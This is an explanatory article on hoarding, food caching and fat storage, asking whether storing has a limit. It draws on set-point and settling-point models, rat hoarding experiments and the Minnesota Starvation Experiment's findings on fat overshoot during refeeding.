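# Hoarding, food caching, fat storage and saving: do systems that regulate a need accumulate without limit?

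## Why a satisfied animal still stores: the basic ideas

The black-capped chickadee, a small North American songbird, hides food and comes back for it later, a habit biologists call caching or hoarding. In late summer, a chickadee near a full feeder eats what it needs and then keeps returning, taking one sunflower seed per visit. Goulart, Gayen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Can optimal caching models predict changes in diurnal feeder use patterns* that about 45 seeds would cover its energy needs for the day, yet the busiest birds they recorded made more than 300 visits. The birds presumably hide the surplus for the winter.

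Chickadees also put on fat each day to get through a night without food. Hibernating mammals fatten for months before they stop eating, and households save part of their income. In each case, storing continues after the immediate need is met. Eating has an obvious end point in fullness, but it is harder to say whether storing has one. The answer depends on a few ideas from physiology and control engineering that are easy to confuse.

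### Homeostasis, the set point and body fat

Homeostasis means keeping an internal quantity, such as body temperature, within a range by correcting departures from it. *Hypothalamic obesity* traces the concept to the physiologists Claude Bernard in 1849 and Walter Cannon in 1926.

A thermostat returns a room to a chosen temperature, the set point, after a disturbance. Suppose the set point is 20 °C. A sensor measures the air temperature, and a controller subtracts that reading from the set point. The difference, called the error signal, turns on the heating if the room is too cold and the cooling if it is too warm. As the room approaches 20 °C, the error falls to zero and the correction stops. The controller responds the same way whether an open window or a cold night caused the drop. *Body weight regulation models in humans* (Fernández-Verdejo, Ravussin and Galgani, 2025) describes homeostasis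 in the body with the same parts: a sensor, a control centre that makes the comparison, an error signal, and effectors that act on it. For body fat, the effectors would be eating and energy expenditure.

In 1953, the British physiologist Gordon Kennedy proposed that the brain regulates body fat by sensing how much there is. He suggested that fat releases some substance into the blood, that the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, senses it, and that eating then rises or falls to hold the total amount of fat constant. The usual view at the time was that the hypothalamus simply switched eating on and off. Kennedy named the process "lipostasis" (Levitsky, 2016, *Gordon C. Kennedy and the Lipostatic Control of Eating*), and the supposed mechanism became known as the lipostat. According to *The Rise and Fall of Physiological Theories*, he never used the term "set point". Richard Keesey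 and Terry Powley applied it to his idea in 1975.

Nobody had identified the signal this proposal required until 1994, when Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues cloned the gene for leptin. Fat cells release this hormone in proportion to the amount of fat tissue, and it acts on receptors in the hypothalamus that influence both appetite and energy use. The few people whose mutations leave them without working leptin eat enormous amounts and become severely obese. In *Set points, settling points and some alternative models*, Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues (2011) count this as strong support for the feedback loop.

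Leptin works more like a thermostat when it falls than when it rises. When it falls, as in a fast, appetite increases and the body uses less energy. When it rises above its usual level, the response is weak, and extra leptin produces only modest weight loss in people who already make the hormone (Speakman and Elmquist, 2022, *Obesity*). Some researchers consider this weak response a fault, which they call leptin resistance. Others take it as a sign that the body has a lower and an upper limit, called intervention points, with little regulation between them. A signal can therefore keep a store from running out without limiting its size. It is also unsettled whether the body regulates fat itself. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues list total weight, lean mass and stored carbohydrate among the other candidates, and note that experiments testing the rival models are lacking.

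### A need met now and a store kept for later

A flow is an amount per unit of time, such as the food an animal eats in a day. A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment, such as the fat on its body or the seeds in its larder. Simple bookkeeping connects them:

store tomorrow = store today + what comes in − what goes out

Hunger in the everyday sense concerns flow, or whether the animal has eaten enough today. An animal can regulate that very well and still end up with a store of almost any size, because the remaining errors add up. Speakman and colleagues give figures that show how small those errors can be. An average 45-year-old man in western Europe expends about 5,180 megajoules in a year. If he gains the half kilogram a year that is typical of western societies, all of it as fat tissue, he has eaten about 13.8 megajoules more than he used. That is a mismatch of 0.27%, or 38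 kilojoules a day, roughly the energy needed to walk 150 metres. At that rate, he is 10 kilograms heavier after twenty years.

According to the same paper, people may hold steady for months and gain most of their weight in short bursts, for instance over holidays, which would produce the same yearly average. Even if daily surpluses and deficits average zero, the store wanders when each day's error is random and independent of the last. Its typical distance from where it started grows with the square root of the number of days. To hold a store near some level, something has to respond to the store's size.

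Jean Mayer made a similar distinction in 1955. He proposed that blood glucose controls eating from meal to meal, and cited Kennedy's hypothesis to explain how weight is regulated over the long run. However, leptin, which tracks the amount of body fat, also drops after a short fast and rises some hours after a meal, according to *Neuroendocrine crosstalk between sex and metabolic hormones*. Its level therefore reflects recent eating as well as stored fat. Speakman and colleagues compare this to a thermostat whose sensor someone keeps dousing with hot and cold water. Leptin might still work as a measure of fat if the brain averages the signal over weeks, but whether it does is uncertain.

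Storing and eating are also different behaviours. Physiologists separate the appetitive side of feeding (searching for food, gathering it and hoarding it) from the consummatory side (eating it). *Neuroendocrine regulation of appetitive ingestive behavior* links the appetitive side to future energy needs and describes the two sides as responding to different conditions through different brain pathways. Fullness could therefore end a meal without reducing the urge to gather. O’Hagan, Donley and colleagues (2025), in *Responses of coal tits (Periparus ater) to aversive food*, propose a similar mechanism for a European relative of the chickadee. In their account, eating and hoarding compete for each item the bird picks up. A few bites lower the motivation to eat, but the motivation to hoard is always high, so the bird hides what is left. The number of seeds already hidden plays no part in this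 account. The hypothesis, which is meant to explain why birds hoard most in autumn, when food is plentiful, still needs testing.

### Fat, larders and money

An animal can store energy inside its body or outside it. Fat, the main internal store, holds 39 kilojoules per gram, compared with 17 for carbohydrate or protein. The body stores fat without water, whereas glycogen, the storage form of carbohydrate, is stored with three times its weight in water. Fat is also always available and hard for other animals to steal. But an animal has to carry its fat, and a heavier bird is slower to escape a hawk and uses more energy to move.

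Food stored outside the body avoids that drawback, which is one reason Goulart and colleagues give for caching. Hamsters and bees bring food to a central place they can defend, a practice known as larder hoarding. Chickadees are scatter hoarders, which hide items singly or in small groups over a wide area, so a thief that finds one cache gets very little. The main risks to external stores are theft (which biologists call pilferage), decay and forgetting. The amount of body fat could influence behaviour through a hormone that fat cells release in proportion to it. No comparable signal is known for seeds scattered through a wood, so a bird that adjusted its hoarding to its total store would presumably have to rely on memory or on what it happened to find when it went back.

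Money is a third kind of store, and only people keep it. Wealth is the amount stored, and saving is the rate at which people add to it. A bank balance weighs nothing, takes up no room and does not rot, although inflation can reduce its value, and its owner can check its exact size. The main drawback of saving is that the owner gives up consumption. Money seems the most likely of the three kinds of store to grow without limit, if any can, because so few physical limits apply to it.

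### What open-ended accumulation means

Open-ended accumulation is storing that does not slow as the store grows and stops only at an outside limit. The definition does not depend on how big the store is or whether the owner has a target.

Speakman and colleagues use a lake as the example. Rain runs in at a rate that has nothing to do with the water level. Water runs out faster the deeper the lake is at its outlet. After a wet spell the lake rises until outflow matches inflow, and then it stays there. An observer might conclude that something was holding the water at a chosen height, but nothing is. Researchers call such a level a settling point. David Wirtshafter and John Davis argued in 1977 that body weight might work like this, and Geary (2018), in *Jack Davis and David Wirtshafter on Settling Points and Parsimony*, sets out the mathematics. Let W be the weight gained since some new push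 to eat began, for instance richer food. Let s be the strength of the push, g the rate at which it turns into weight, and h the strength with which weight already gained holds back further gain. Then

rate of gain = g × (s − hW)

and the weight gained by time t is

W(t) = (s/h) × (1 − e^(−ght)).

The exponential term shrinks towards zero, so weight levels off at s/h. Doubling the push (s) doubles the final gain, while doubling the feedback (h) halves it. Geary distinguishes this settling point, which is an output of the system, from a thermostat's set point, which is an input.

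Under the same equation, the store grows without limit only if h is zero, meaning that the existing store has no effect on further storing. The rate of gain then stays at gs, and the store after time t is gst. A set point can prevent this, and so can any other feedback from the size of the store that is strong enough. An animal with no set point may therefore accumulate very little.

So the same three questions apply to a bird, a hamster and a household. What signal drives storing (for example, hunger, day length, a shrinking store or fear of a bad year)? Does storing slow as the store grows? What stops it?

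The last question has several possible answers, which call for different evidence. The owner may have a regulated target, adding to the store when it is below a certain level and drawing it down or letting it shrink when it is above that level. Removing part of a larder should then increase hoarding until the larder returns to its previous size, and adding to the larder should reduce hoarding.

Storing may also stop because each further unit is a greater burden to keep than the last. For a bird, the growing burden is danger from predators. *Fatness and fitness* (Higginson, McNamara and Houston, 2016) puts the best level of fat where the extra risk of being eaten equals the reduction in the risk of starving, and in the model that level moves when the danger changes. Such a burden can limit storing directly, as when a loaded animal can hardly run. It can also act over many generations by shaping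 the target level at which the animal stops storing. The same animal can be limited in both ways.

The remaining possibility is that storing continues at full pace until room, food or time runs out, as when the burrow fills, snow covers the seeds or the saver dies. Only this kind of stop fits the definition of open-ended accumulation. Changing the limit tests for it, because an animal given a bigger burrow or a longer autumn should then build a correspondingly larger store.

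Each of these checks can mislead. Recovery after a loss, for example, can happen without a target. Speakman and colleagues imagine a man who eats and expends 12 megajoules a day, then cuts his intake to 9. He loses weight, and because a smaller body uses less energy, his weight levels off once his expenditure has also fallen to 9. When he goes back to eating 12, he returns to his old weight and stays there. He seems to be defending that weight, but he has only resumed his old diet. Evidence of a target has to include something more, such as eating above the former level until the loss is recovered.

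### Large stores and moving targets

A large store does not by itself show that storing has no limit, since the target may be large. Suppose a bird had to live on its caches alone for 150 winter days at 45 seeds a day. It would need 6,750 seeds, more in cold weather, and twice as many if thieves took half, so a store that looks excessive in September may barely last until March. Nor does a small store show that storing has a limit, since the owner may have been storing as fast as it could when the food ran out. Testing for a limit requires measuring how the rate of storing changes as the store fills, which a single measurement of its size cannot show.

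A rising target can also look like no target at all. The biologist Nicholas Mrosovsky used the word rheostasis for cases in which the body still defends a level but the level changes (Wood, 2025, *Perspective*). In hibernation, for example, a golden hamster may cool from about 37 °C to as little as 8 °C, and its brain still controls its temperature while it is cold. *Kinorhesis* links rheostasis to daily and yearly rhythms in particular, and lists "predictive homeostasis" as another term for adjustments to changes that recur regularly.

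An animal that gains fat every week of the autumn may be following a rising target, or it may have no target and no other feedback from its fat. Both can produce the same growth curve, but the animal would respond differently to a disturbance. If it has a rising target, it should eat its way back to the curve when made thinner than that day's target, and ease off when made fatter until the curve catches up. If it has no target or other feedback, an animal that loses fat goes on gaining at the old rate and finishes the autumn lighter by the amount it lost. *Variable setpoint as a relaxing component in physiological control* quotes Stephen Woods and Douglas Ramsay, who described the same difficulty for homeostasis in general. When a regulated quantity changes, something outside may have forced it away from its defended level, or the defended level may itself have moved.

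If a set point can move, any increase can be explained as a rise in the set point unless researchers have to show that the new level is defended. Speakman and colleagues raise this objection about human obesity, arguing that a set point that shifts with marriage, social class and hours of television is no longer a "set" point. The objection is weaker for seasonal change, because the shift comes at a predictable time and researchers can disturb the animal at several points during it to see whether it returns to the seasonal curve.

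## Laboratory rats and the first hoarding experiments, 1939 to 1980

The first experiments on hoarding used laboratory rats. In the standard procedure, a rat lives alone in a cage with a sliding door, which opens onto an alley with a bin of food pellets at the far end. Once a day the experimenter opens the door, usually for about half an hour, and counts the pellets the rat brings home as its hoarding score. The psychologist Wolfe began this work in 1939, as Bentley recounts in *The Effects of Subcortical Brain Damage on Hoarding, Nest Building, and Avoidance* (1967). Bentley's own alley was four feet long.

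John Stamm's article *Hoarding*, on his research at the California Institute of Technology, describes how rats behave in this test. A rat almost always spends days, sometimes weeks, exploring the alley and trying to escape before it abruptly starts hoarding pellets from the bin. Its score peaks within a few days, at up to 120 pellets in half an hour, and may then sink slowly to a long-lasting average. The score varies a good deal from day to day, but a rat very rarely stops hoarding altogether.

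The length of the session probably did not set that lasting level. Stamm's rats took about 7 seconds to fetch a pellet, so even 120 pellets would take only about 14 minutes. Unfamiliar conditions can lower a score for reasons unrelated to need. Rats in a strange cage hoarded about a tenth as many pellets as in their own, and a new batch of pellets cut the average score to a third on the first day.

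### What food deprivation does

Wolfe tested whether a poor diet makes rats hoard. Rats given milk, lettuce and cod liver oil along with their pellets hoarded 0.9 pellets each, while a control group on ordinary pellets hoarded 47.6. Bentley points out that Wolfe fed the controls just enough to keep their weight steady, which is a form of deprivation for a young rat that should be growing. The controls may have hoarded because they had too little food rather than the wrong food. In 1948 Bindra gave rats unlimited amounts of diets that lacked carbohydrate, protein or minerals, and they hoarded no differently from rats on a normal diet.

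Morgan, Stellar and Johnson directly tested how the amount of food affected hoarding in 1943. They found that depriving rats of food before the trials increased hoarding, as Guerra notes in *The effect of preweaning infantile food deprivation on hoarding in adult rats* (1973). According to Bentley, all investigators agreed that deprivation makes rats start hoarding sooner and hoard more. The deprivation was often moderate. Stamm describes a ration of about 15 grams of pellets before each trial, and Bentley reduced her rats to 90% of their starting weight over a week.

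Rats that had not eaten before a session stopped to eat the first pellets they carried home, and they hoarded less well than rats that had just had their ration. So a shortage lasting days increases hoarding, but hunger during the session reduces it. This fits the distinction physiologists make between gathering food and eating it. Attempts to trace the signal to blood sugar failed, since neither insulin nor glucose injections changed hoarding. Evidence of a role for hormones and brain peptides came only from later work on hamsters.

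A food shortage early in life can also increase hoarding in adulthood. Hunt found this in 1941, when he subjected young rats to what he called feeding frustration and tested them as adults, and he and three colleagues found the same in 1947. If the rats had recovered by adulthood, a present deficit cannot explain the result. They may have learned that food is unreliable, or the shortage may have permanently changed the level at which they begin to store. But an early shortage can also stunt growth, and a stunted adult might still be below the weight its body defends.

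### Hoarding by well-fed rats

Deprivation increases hoarding, but rats also hoard without it. Both Bentley and Guerra cite experiments in which undeprived rats carried food home. Stamm wrote that "a hoarding drive always exists" and that a rat shows it once it is familiar with its surroundings. When experimenters gave hoarding rats a continuous supply of food, their hoarding scores could stay high for several days. The scores then dropped sharply, though usually not to zero.

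How much hoarding remained depended partly on inheritance. Stamm compared inbred strains under the same conditions and found that a black hooded strain hoarded a median of 47 pellets per trial, and an Irish strain 7. He then kept a pile of pellets in every cage at all times. The Irish rats had nearly stopped hoarding by the fifth day, but the hooded rats were still bringing some pellets home after 16 days.

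A deficit is not enough to cause hoarding either. Stamm removed a strip of cortex along the midline of the brain in 15 rats, about 13% of the cortical surface, and their hoarding scores fell by an average of 73%. Damage of the same size at the sides of the brain made no appreciable difference in 8 other rats. The rats with midline damage were on the same restricted feeding, weighed the same and fetched pellets just as fast. They took a few pellets home and ate them to meet their need, but left the rest in the bin.

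Rats hoard selectively, responding to the usefulness of the material. Stamm reports that they refused wooden blocks that looked and smelled like food pellets. Rats short of water, however, would hoard water-soaked cotton. Miller and Postman let rats that had grown up together hoard at the same time from a shared bin. Some preferred to take pellets from other rats' cages, and the owners did not resist. Miller and Postman took this as evidence that the goal is hoarding itself and not the pile it produces, but that cannot be quite right, because rats are selective about what they carry.

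### The line between body weight and hoarding

The physiologists Marc Fantino and Michel Cabanac put the effect of deprivation into a quantitative form in 1980. They plotted the amount of food rats hoarded against the rats' body weight, and found that hoarding increased in proportion to the weight lost. Gosselin and Cabanac (1998), in *Hoarding Behavior in Obese and Control Rats*, write the fitted line as

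y = ax + b

where y is the amount of food hoarded, x is the rat's body weight, a is the slope and b is the value of y where x is zero. The slope is negative, since a rat hoards less the heavier it is. No rat weighs nothing, so b means little by itself, but together with the slope it gives the weight at which hoarding reaches zero, −b/a. In an earlier paper, *Ever Higher* (1996), Gosselin and Cabanac treat that weight as an indication of the rat's set point.

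Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rat hoards 60 grams of food in a session when it weighs 340 grams, and 30 grams when it weighs 370. Each gram of added weight reduces the hoard by a gram, so a is −1 and b is 400. The line reaches zero at 400 grams. If W* stands for that weight and k for the slope without its minus sign, the same line is

food hoarded = k × (W* − body weight).

This equation describes a proportional controller, which adjusts the strength of its correction to the size of the error. A simple thermostat only turns the heating fully on or fully off. In the rat, the error is the missing weight, so a rat that is missing twice as much weight hoards twice as much. Engineers call k the gain. The rat hoards less and less as its weight approaches W*, and it stops at W*.

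The slope depends on the effort of fetching food. In *Rats eating and hoarding as a function of body weight and cost of foraging* (1989), rats had two hours a day to leave a warm shelter and fetch food from 1, 4 or 16 metres away in an alley at −15 °C. The experimenters lowered the rats' weight in steps by spacing the sessions further apart, and then let them recover. At each distance, the thinner the rats were, the more they hoarded. A longer distance flattened the line but did not change the estimated set point. In the invented example, distant food might halve k to 0.5. The 340-gram rat would then bring home 30 grams instead of 60, but its hoarding would still reach zero at 400 grams.

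The rats ate the same amount in the two hours however much weight they had lost. Starved people, by contrast, eat far more when food returns. The rats responded to starvation mainly by carrying food home, where in nature they would presumably eat it.

A flatter line can still leave an animal thinner, even if its set point is the same. When something drains a store steadily, a proportional controller can match the drain only while some error remains. Suppose the rat needs 10 grams a day beyond what it eats on the spot, and has to get them from its hoard. With a k of 1 and one session a day, its weight settles 10 grams below W*, the deficit at which it hoards 10 grams. With a k of 0.5, it settles 20 grams below.

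It is less clear what the rats are regulating. Cabanac and Gosselin (1996), in *Ponderostat*, measured body fat as well as weight, estimating fat from the body's electrical conductivity. The amount hoarded was inversely proportional to fat content, which they say satisfies a necessary condition for a lipostat. However, they had only three rats, and a rat that loses weight through hunger also loses fat, so one would expect this result whether hoarding follows fat or total weight.

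The line also does not show that a rat resists becoming too heavy. The hoarding score cannot fall below zero, so it is zero above W* whether the rat is 5 grams over or 100. Hoarding scores alone therefore cannot show whether W* is a set point or the lower of two intervention points, the weight at which the rat begins to defend against loss.

### How well the line holds up

Cabanac and Charron (2003), in *Influence of pellet size on rat's hoarding behavior*, call the hoarding threshold "routinely used" for assessing how a rat regulates its weight. But much of the supporting work comes from Cabanac and his colleagues. The line is also hard to reconcile with the older finding that well-fed rats hoard, because a rat that eats freely should be at or near W*, where the line predicts no hoarding.

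Growth may explain part of the discrepancy. In *Ever Higher*, Gosselin and Cabanac describe a set point that rises constantly in growing Zucker rats, a strain in which some animals inherit obesity. If a young rat's set point rises while an experimenter holds its weight still, its deficit grows every day. Wolfe's controls were in this position, so their 47.6 pellets fit the proportional account fairly well. Growth is a weaker explanation for undeprived rats, since nothing stopped them from eating enough to keep up.

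Temperature is another complication. McCleary and Morgan kept rats in an unheated attic over a winter and found that they hoarded more as it got colder. If cold adds a fixed amount to hoarding at every weight, the line relating hoarding to body weight shifts upwards and reaches zero at a higher weight. A researcher who reads that weight as the set point would conclude that the rat is defending a heavier body, when it may only be preparing for winter. The experiment with food at different distances took place at −15 °C throughout, so it cannot rule this out.

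A more recent experiment, in mice rather than rats, found no significant relation between weight and hoarding. Nikray, Karimi and colleagues (2018), in *An effort toward molecular biology of food deprivation induced food hoarding*, restricted the food of male mice and then gave each one access to 100 grams of pellets overnight. The mice they classed as hoarders took home about 37 grams on average, more than their own body weight, and the non-hoarders took about 1 gram, yet the two groups weighed nearly the same. Across all the mice, the correlation between weight beforehand and food hoarded was 0.27, which was not statistically significant. It was also positive, whereas the proportional account predicts a negative correlation.

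This evidence against the line is weaker than it looks, because Cabanac and Gosselin followed the same rats as their weight changed, whereas Nikray and colleagues compared different mice on one night. A 22-gram mouse may be at its normal weight, and a 25-gram mouse well below its own. Still, if two mice with similar deficits can differ thirtyfold in how much they collect, the deficit explains only a small part of how much a given animal stores.

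### The effect of taking the hoard away

In the standard test, the experimenter counts the pellets after each session and returns them to the bin, so the rat comes back to an empty cage every day. This makes Stamm's lasting level of hoarding hard to interpret, because the daily scores don't show whether a rat would accumulate without limit. A rat that stops once it has 50 pellets at home would score 50 every day, and so would a rat that carries home 50 pellets a day regardless of how many are already there. If the pellets stayed in the cage and neither rat ate any, after ten days the first would have 50 and the second would have 500.

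Rats hoarded less when Stamm kept a pile of pellets in the cage. But they could also eat from the pile at any time, so they may have hoarded less because their store was full or because they were no longer short of food.

Removing the hoard helps in measuring the proportional response, because the experimenter can hold a rat at a chosen deficit and see how much it carries without the rat eating the hoard and changing its weight. Engineers measure a controller's gain in much the same way, by disconnecting its output from the thing it controls. With the hoard removed, however, the experiment cannot show whether hoarding restores the lost weight.

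Phillips, Robinson and Davey (1989), in *Food hoarding behaviour in the golden hamster (Mesocricetus auratus)*, tested this by giving hamsters limited access to food. The hamsters took more food to their hoards but did not eat more at each meal. Hoarding can make up for a restricted food supply, since hamsters that kept their hoards stayed at about the weight of those that could feed freely, while hamsters whose hoards were taken away quickly lost weight.

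Phillips and colleagues also found that changing the size of the hoard changed how much the hamsters stored, even though their body weight stayed the same. Fantino and Cabanac's line does not account for this effect because it predicts hoarding from body weight alone. If rats also respond to the size of their hoard, the weight at which they stop hoarding will depend partly on how much food the experimenter has left in the cage.

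## The Minnesota Starvation Experiment and the return of body fat, 1944 to the present

Rats that have gone short of food hoard more of it, whereas starved people mostly eat the extra food, and many end up fatter than they were before. The most detailed record of this comes from an experiment at the University of Minnesota in 1944 and 1945. *They starved so that others be better fed* (2005) recounts how 36 conscientious objectors agreed to go hungry for six months to help the physiologist Ancel Keys learn how to feed civilians starved by the war.

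### Six months on half rations

The men lived in the laboratory and ate normally for the first 12 weeks. They then spent 24 weeks on two meals a day, mostly bread, potatoes, cereals, turnips and cabbage. Hargrove, Heinz and Heinz (2008), in *Modeling transitions in body composition*, put their intake at about 3,490 kilocalories a day before the starvation, 1,620 in the first half of it and 1,510 in the second. The men still had to walk 22 miles a week. Two left before the starvation ended, one with a urinary disorder and one for psychological reasons, according to the preliminary report by Keys, Brozek and colleagues (1945), *Experimental Starvation in Man*. Later analyses cover 32 men.

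For the first 12 weeks of refeeding, Keys restricted how much the men ate. He divided them into four groups and gave each a different amount of food, but even the best-fed group got less than it had before the starvation. Twelve men then stayed for eight more weeks and ate as much as they liked.

During the starvation, the men's average weight fell from 69.4 to 52.6 kilograms. Their fat fell from 9.8 to 3.0 kilograms and their fat-free mass from 59.6 to 49.5. The fall in fat-free mass understates the loss of tissue, because a starved body holds extra water. Dulloo, Miles-Chan and Schutz (2018) correct for this water in *Collateral fattening in body composition autoregulation* and give the losses as about 25% of body weight, 70% of fat and 27% of fat-free mass.

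The men's weight was nearly steady by week 24, as Keys's team had planned. The team had adjusted each man's bread and potatoes every week to produce this plateau, so it does not show that the men's bodies had begun to defend a lower weight. Their hunger kept growing for the whole six months. Their resting energy use had also fallen, from 1,608 kilocalories a day to 994. Hargrove and colleagues calculate that the loss of lean tissue alone would have lowered it only to 1,486.

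### Hoarding by starving men

Some of the men read cookbooks, collected recipes and kitchen utensils, and hoarded food, according to *Effects of Starvation* (2022), a guide from InsideOut Institute, an Australian eating-disorders institute. *The Biology of Human Starvation* (1950), the full account by Keys and four colleagues, also describes men who bought old books, second-hand clothes and knick-knacks they could hardly afford, and who were afterwards puzzled about why.

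Smith (2023) suggests in *Similarities and differences regarding acute anorexia nervosa and semi-starvation* that hoarding food may be a survival strategy. The men also had a practical reason to gather pillows and blankets, because they had lost so much flesh that ordinary chairs hurt. Their knick-knacks are harder to explain. Unlike Stamm's rats, which refused even imitation pellets, these men acquired things that had nothing to do with food.

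Starvation may increase a general urge to acquire, or it may just weaken self-control. *Does Hunger Contribute to Socioeconomic Gradients in Behavior?* lists poor impulse control and impulsive spending sprees among the effects of the experiment, and reports that these symptoms disappeared once the men were eating again. Impulsive buying is not necessarily hoarding, and the accounts do not include how many things each man owned or whether he collected less as he accumulated more. They are evidence that deprivation can set off hoarding in people, but they do not show whether such hoarding has a limit.

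### How the fat came back

When the restrictions ended, the 12 remaining men ate much more than they had before the experiment. *Human pattern of food intake and fuel-partitioning during weight recovery after starvation* (Dulloo, 1997) describes how they kept overeating for several weeks after regaining their old weight. After eight weeks they had more fat than at the start of the experiment. *How dieting might make some fatter* (Jacquet, Schutz and colleagues, 2020) puts the average excess at 4 kilograms, with a range from 0 to 9. Keys called the condition "post-starvation obesity".

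Kennedy's lipostat does not predict this, because overeating driven by missing fat should stop once the fat is back. In the 1990s the physiologist Abdul Dulloo and his colleagues reexamined the individual men's records and proposed that missing lean tissue also makes people hungry.

Their account begins with how weight loss is divided between fat and lean tissue. Some men lost mostly fat, while others lost a larger share of lean tissue. The best predictor was how fat a man had been at the start, with leaner men losing proportionally more lean tissue. When the men regained weight, each tended to regain fat and lean tissue in much the same proportions as he had lost them. If nothing else had affected those proportions, a man's fat and lean tissue would have returned to their old levels at the same time.

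Fat returned faster because the men's bodies were still saving energy. This saving is called *adaptive thermogenesis*, a change in heat production beyond what the change in body tissue explains. *Autoregulation of body composition during weight recovery in human* (1996) compares the 32 men at week 12 of refeeding. Men who had recovered less of their lost fat had a resting metabolism further below the level expected for their lean tissue. The size of this gap did not depend on how much lean tissue they had recovered. Dulloo estimates the saving at 10 to 15% of basal metabolism over the whole recovery of fat. For a man who normally burns 1,600 kilocalories a day at rest, that is 160 to 240 kilocalories a day, about the energy in 17 to 26 grams of fat.

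Animal experiments support this step more directly. Dulloo and a colleague underfed laboratory animals, then gave them the same amount of food as control animals of the same weight. The two groups built protein at the same rate, but the recovering animals put on fat two to three times as fast because they used 10 to 15% less energy. This energy saving can be hard to detect in people. Studies that refed people more generously than Keys did have found normal or even high metabolic rates. Dulloo replies that building new tissue uses energy, which hides the saving. His explanation is plausible, but it means that a normal metabolic rate is not evidence against the theory.

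So a man's fat returns to its old level before his lean tissue does, and he stays hungry. He cannot rebuild lean tissue without also gaining some fat, so eating enough to restore his muscles and organs makes him fatter than he was before he starved. Dulloo and colleagues call this collateral fattening.

*Poststarvation hyperphagia and body fat overshooting in humans* (1997) found evidence for the second source of hunger by comparing the 12 men who ate freely. The less fat a man had recovered when free eating began, the more he overate during the next eight weeks (a correlation of −0.6). Men who had recovered less lean tissue also overate more (−0.5), and this relationship remained after adjusting for the differences in fat.

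### One appetite and two shortages

A simple equation shows how the overshoot arises. Let F be the kilograms of fat a man is still missing and L the kilograms of lean tissue. Let a and b be the strength of his response to each. Then

extra eating = aF + bL.

He has two shortages, but he can correct them only by eating more.

Suppose he has lost 7 kilograms of fat and 10 of lean tissue, which is close to the Minnesota average before the correction for water. If he regained them in the same proportions, he would recover both after gaining 17 kilograms. But suppose his lowered heat production makes half of every regained kilogram fat. After gaining 14 kilograms, he has all 7 kilograms of fat back, but only 7 of the 10 kilograms of lean tissue. F is zero but L is 3, so he keeps overeating. Regaining the last 3 kilograms of lean tissue adds another 3 kilograms of fat. When he stops overeating,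 he is 3 kilograms heavier than before the starvation, and all of the excess is fat.

Jacquet and colleagues put the same bookkeeping into a formula:

fat overshoot = (share of lean tissue in the loss ÷ share of lean tissue in the regain − 1) × weight lost

In the example, lean tissue made up 10/17 of the weight lost and 1/2 of the weight regained, so the formula gives 3 kilograms. The formula is exact whenever lean tissue returns to its old level and no further, but it does not explain why the two shares differ.

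The result also depends on how surplus fat affects appetite. Suppose that a and b are equal, and that a kilogram of surplus fat reduces eating as much as a kilogram of missing fat increases it. The two terms would then cancel out, and the man would stop overeating, while he had 1.5 kilograms too much fat and 1.5 kilograms too little lean tissue. He can rebuild all his lean tissue by overeating only if surplus fat does little to curb his appetite, which fits the body's weak response to rising leptin.

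On this account, lean tissue sets the limit on the overeating. Fat can rise past its old level because the body is still restoring lean tissue.

### How far the evidence goes

Twelve men is a small sample for an argument that rests on differences between them. In a group that size, a simple correlation has to be about 0.58 or stronger to be statistically significant by the usual test, so the lean-tissue result is not significant on its own. Dulloo also reports a statistical model in which fat recovery, lean recovery and the shortfall in food during the restricted weeks together account for about 80% of the variation in overeating, with fat recovery the strongest predictor. But a model with three predictors can fit 12 people closely by chance.

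The records also end too soon to show that overeating stops when lean tissue is fully restored, so that conclusion is an inference from the trend. The group's overeating faded as its lean tissue approached its original level, but Jacquet and colleagues found that 11 of the 12 men were still short of lean tissue in the final week. To estimate the full overshoot, the researchers had to extrapolate each man's recovery beyond the end of the experiment.

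In 2006, Kevin Hall offered a different explanation based on his mathematical model of the men's metabolism. The men ate a fattier diet once they could choose their food, and in the model this change could account for fat returning ahead of lean tissue. Jacquet and colleagues accept that diet may have contributed, but point out that fat was already returning faster during the restricted weeks, when the men ate less fat than before the experiment. This is a good reason to doubt that diet was the whole cause, though diet may still be why fat later rose so far past its old level.

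Other cases show a similar overshoot in less controlled conditions. Dulloo describes a 59-year-old man who skied across Greenland and came home underweight. Two to three weeks later he had regained his weight and fat but was still a kilogram short of fat-free mass, and he was eating about 360 kilocalories a day more than usual. After four months he had 2.5 kilograms more fat than before the trip, and he was still short of lean tissue and still overeating. In Switzerland, doctors followed 700 people through wartime rationing. When food became plentiful again, they exceeded their old weight by an average of 6.5 kilograms. This is the largest overshoot in Dulloo's comparison of five studies, but much else changed in Switzerland when the war ended, and the figure is for weight, with no separate measure of fat.

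The theory predicts that lean people should overshoot by more, because they lose proportionally more lean tissue. The Minnesota men followed this pattern. Jacquet and colleagues fitted a curve to the men's results. For a loss of 20 kilograms, it gives an overshoot of about 6 kilograms in a man who starts with 10% body fat and 2 kilograms in a man who starts with 20%.

Jacquet and colleagues report that their model closely predicts the fat overshoot in soldiers training as US Army Rangers, who were not in the group used to fit the curve. The soldiers lost about 12% of their weight during eight weeks of hard exercise and too little food, then overshot their old level of fat by an average of 4 to 5 kilograms. However, the comparison uses only two group averages, each from 10 men. The size of the overshoot is also a little puzzling, because the formula makes overshoot proportional to the weight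 lost, yet the Rangers lost about half as large a share of their weight as the Minnesota men and overshot by at least as much. The Rangers may have been leaner to begin with. They also ate a fattier diet while they recovered, so Hall's explanation is again possible.

In a milder experiment in 2015, Manfred Müller and colleagues underfed volunteers for three weeks, and the volunteers lost about 6% of their fat. When they ate normally again, fat did not return ahead of lean tissue. Dulloo and colleagues conclude that the energy-saving response occurs only after a larger loss, since the studies that found it involved losses of more than a third of body fat. They proposed this threshold after seeing the result, so testing it would require studies of losses between 6% and a third.

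### Whether the surplus lasts

The Minnesota men seem to have lost their extra fat. InsideOut Institute's *The Effects of Starvation* reports that they reached about 10% above their original weight, then slimmed gradually over the next six months to near their starting weight. *The Minnesota Starvation Study*, from F.E.A.S.T., a charity for families affected by eating disorders, reports that the return took about a year. Both are second-hand summaries, and 10% is about twice the excess that Dulloo gives for the 12 men at week 20, so the exact course is uncertain. In Hall's model, the men also return to their original body composition, after more than a year on their old diet and level of activity.

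The men may have returned to a settling point simply by going back to their usual meals. Surplus fat may instead have reduced their appetite, which would also have brought their fat back down, probably faster. The follow-up data can't distinguish between these explanations without a record of what the men ate.

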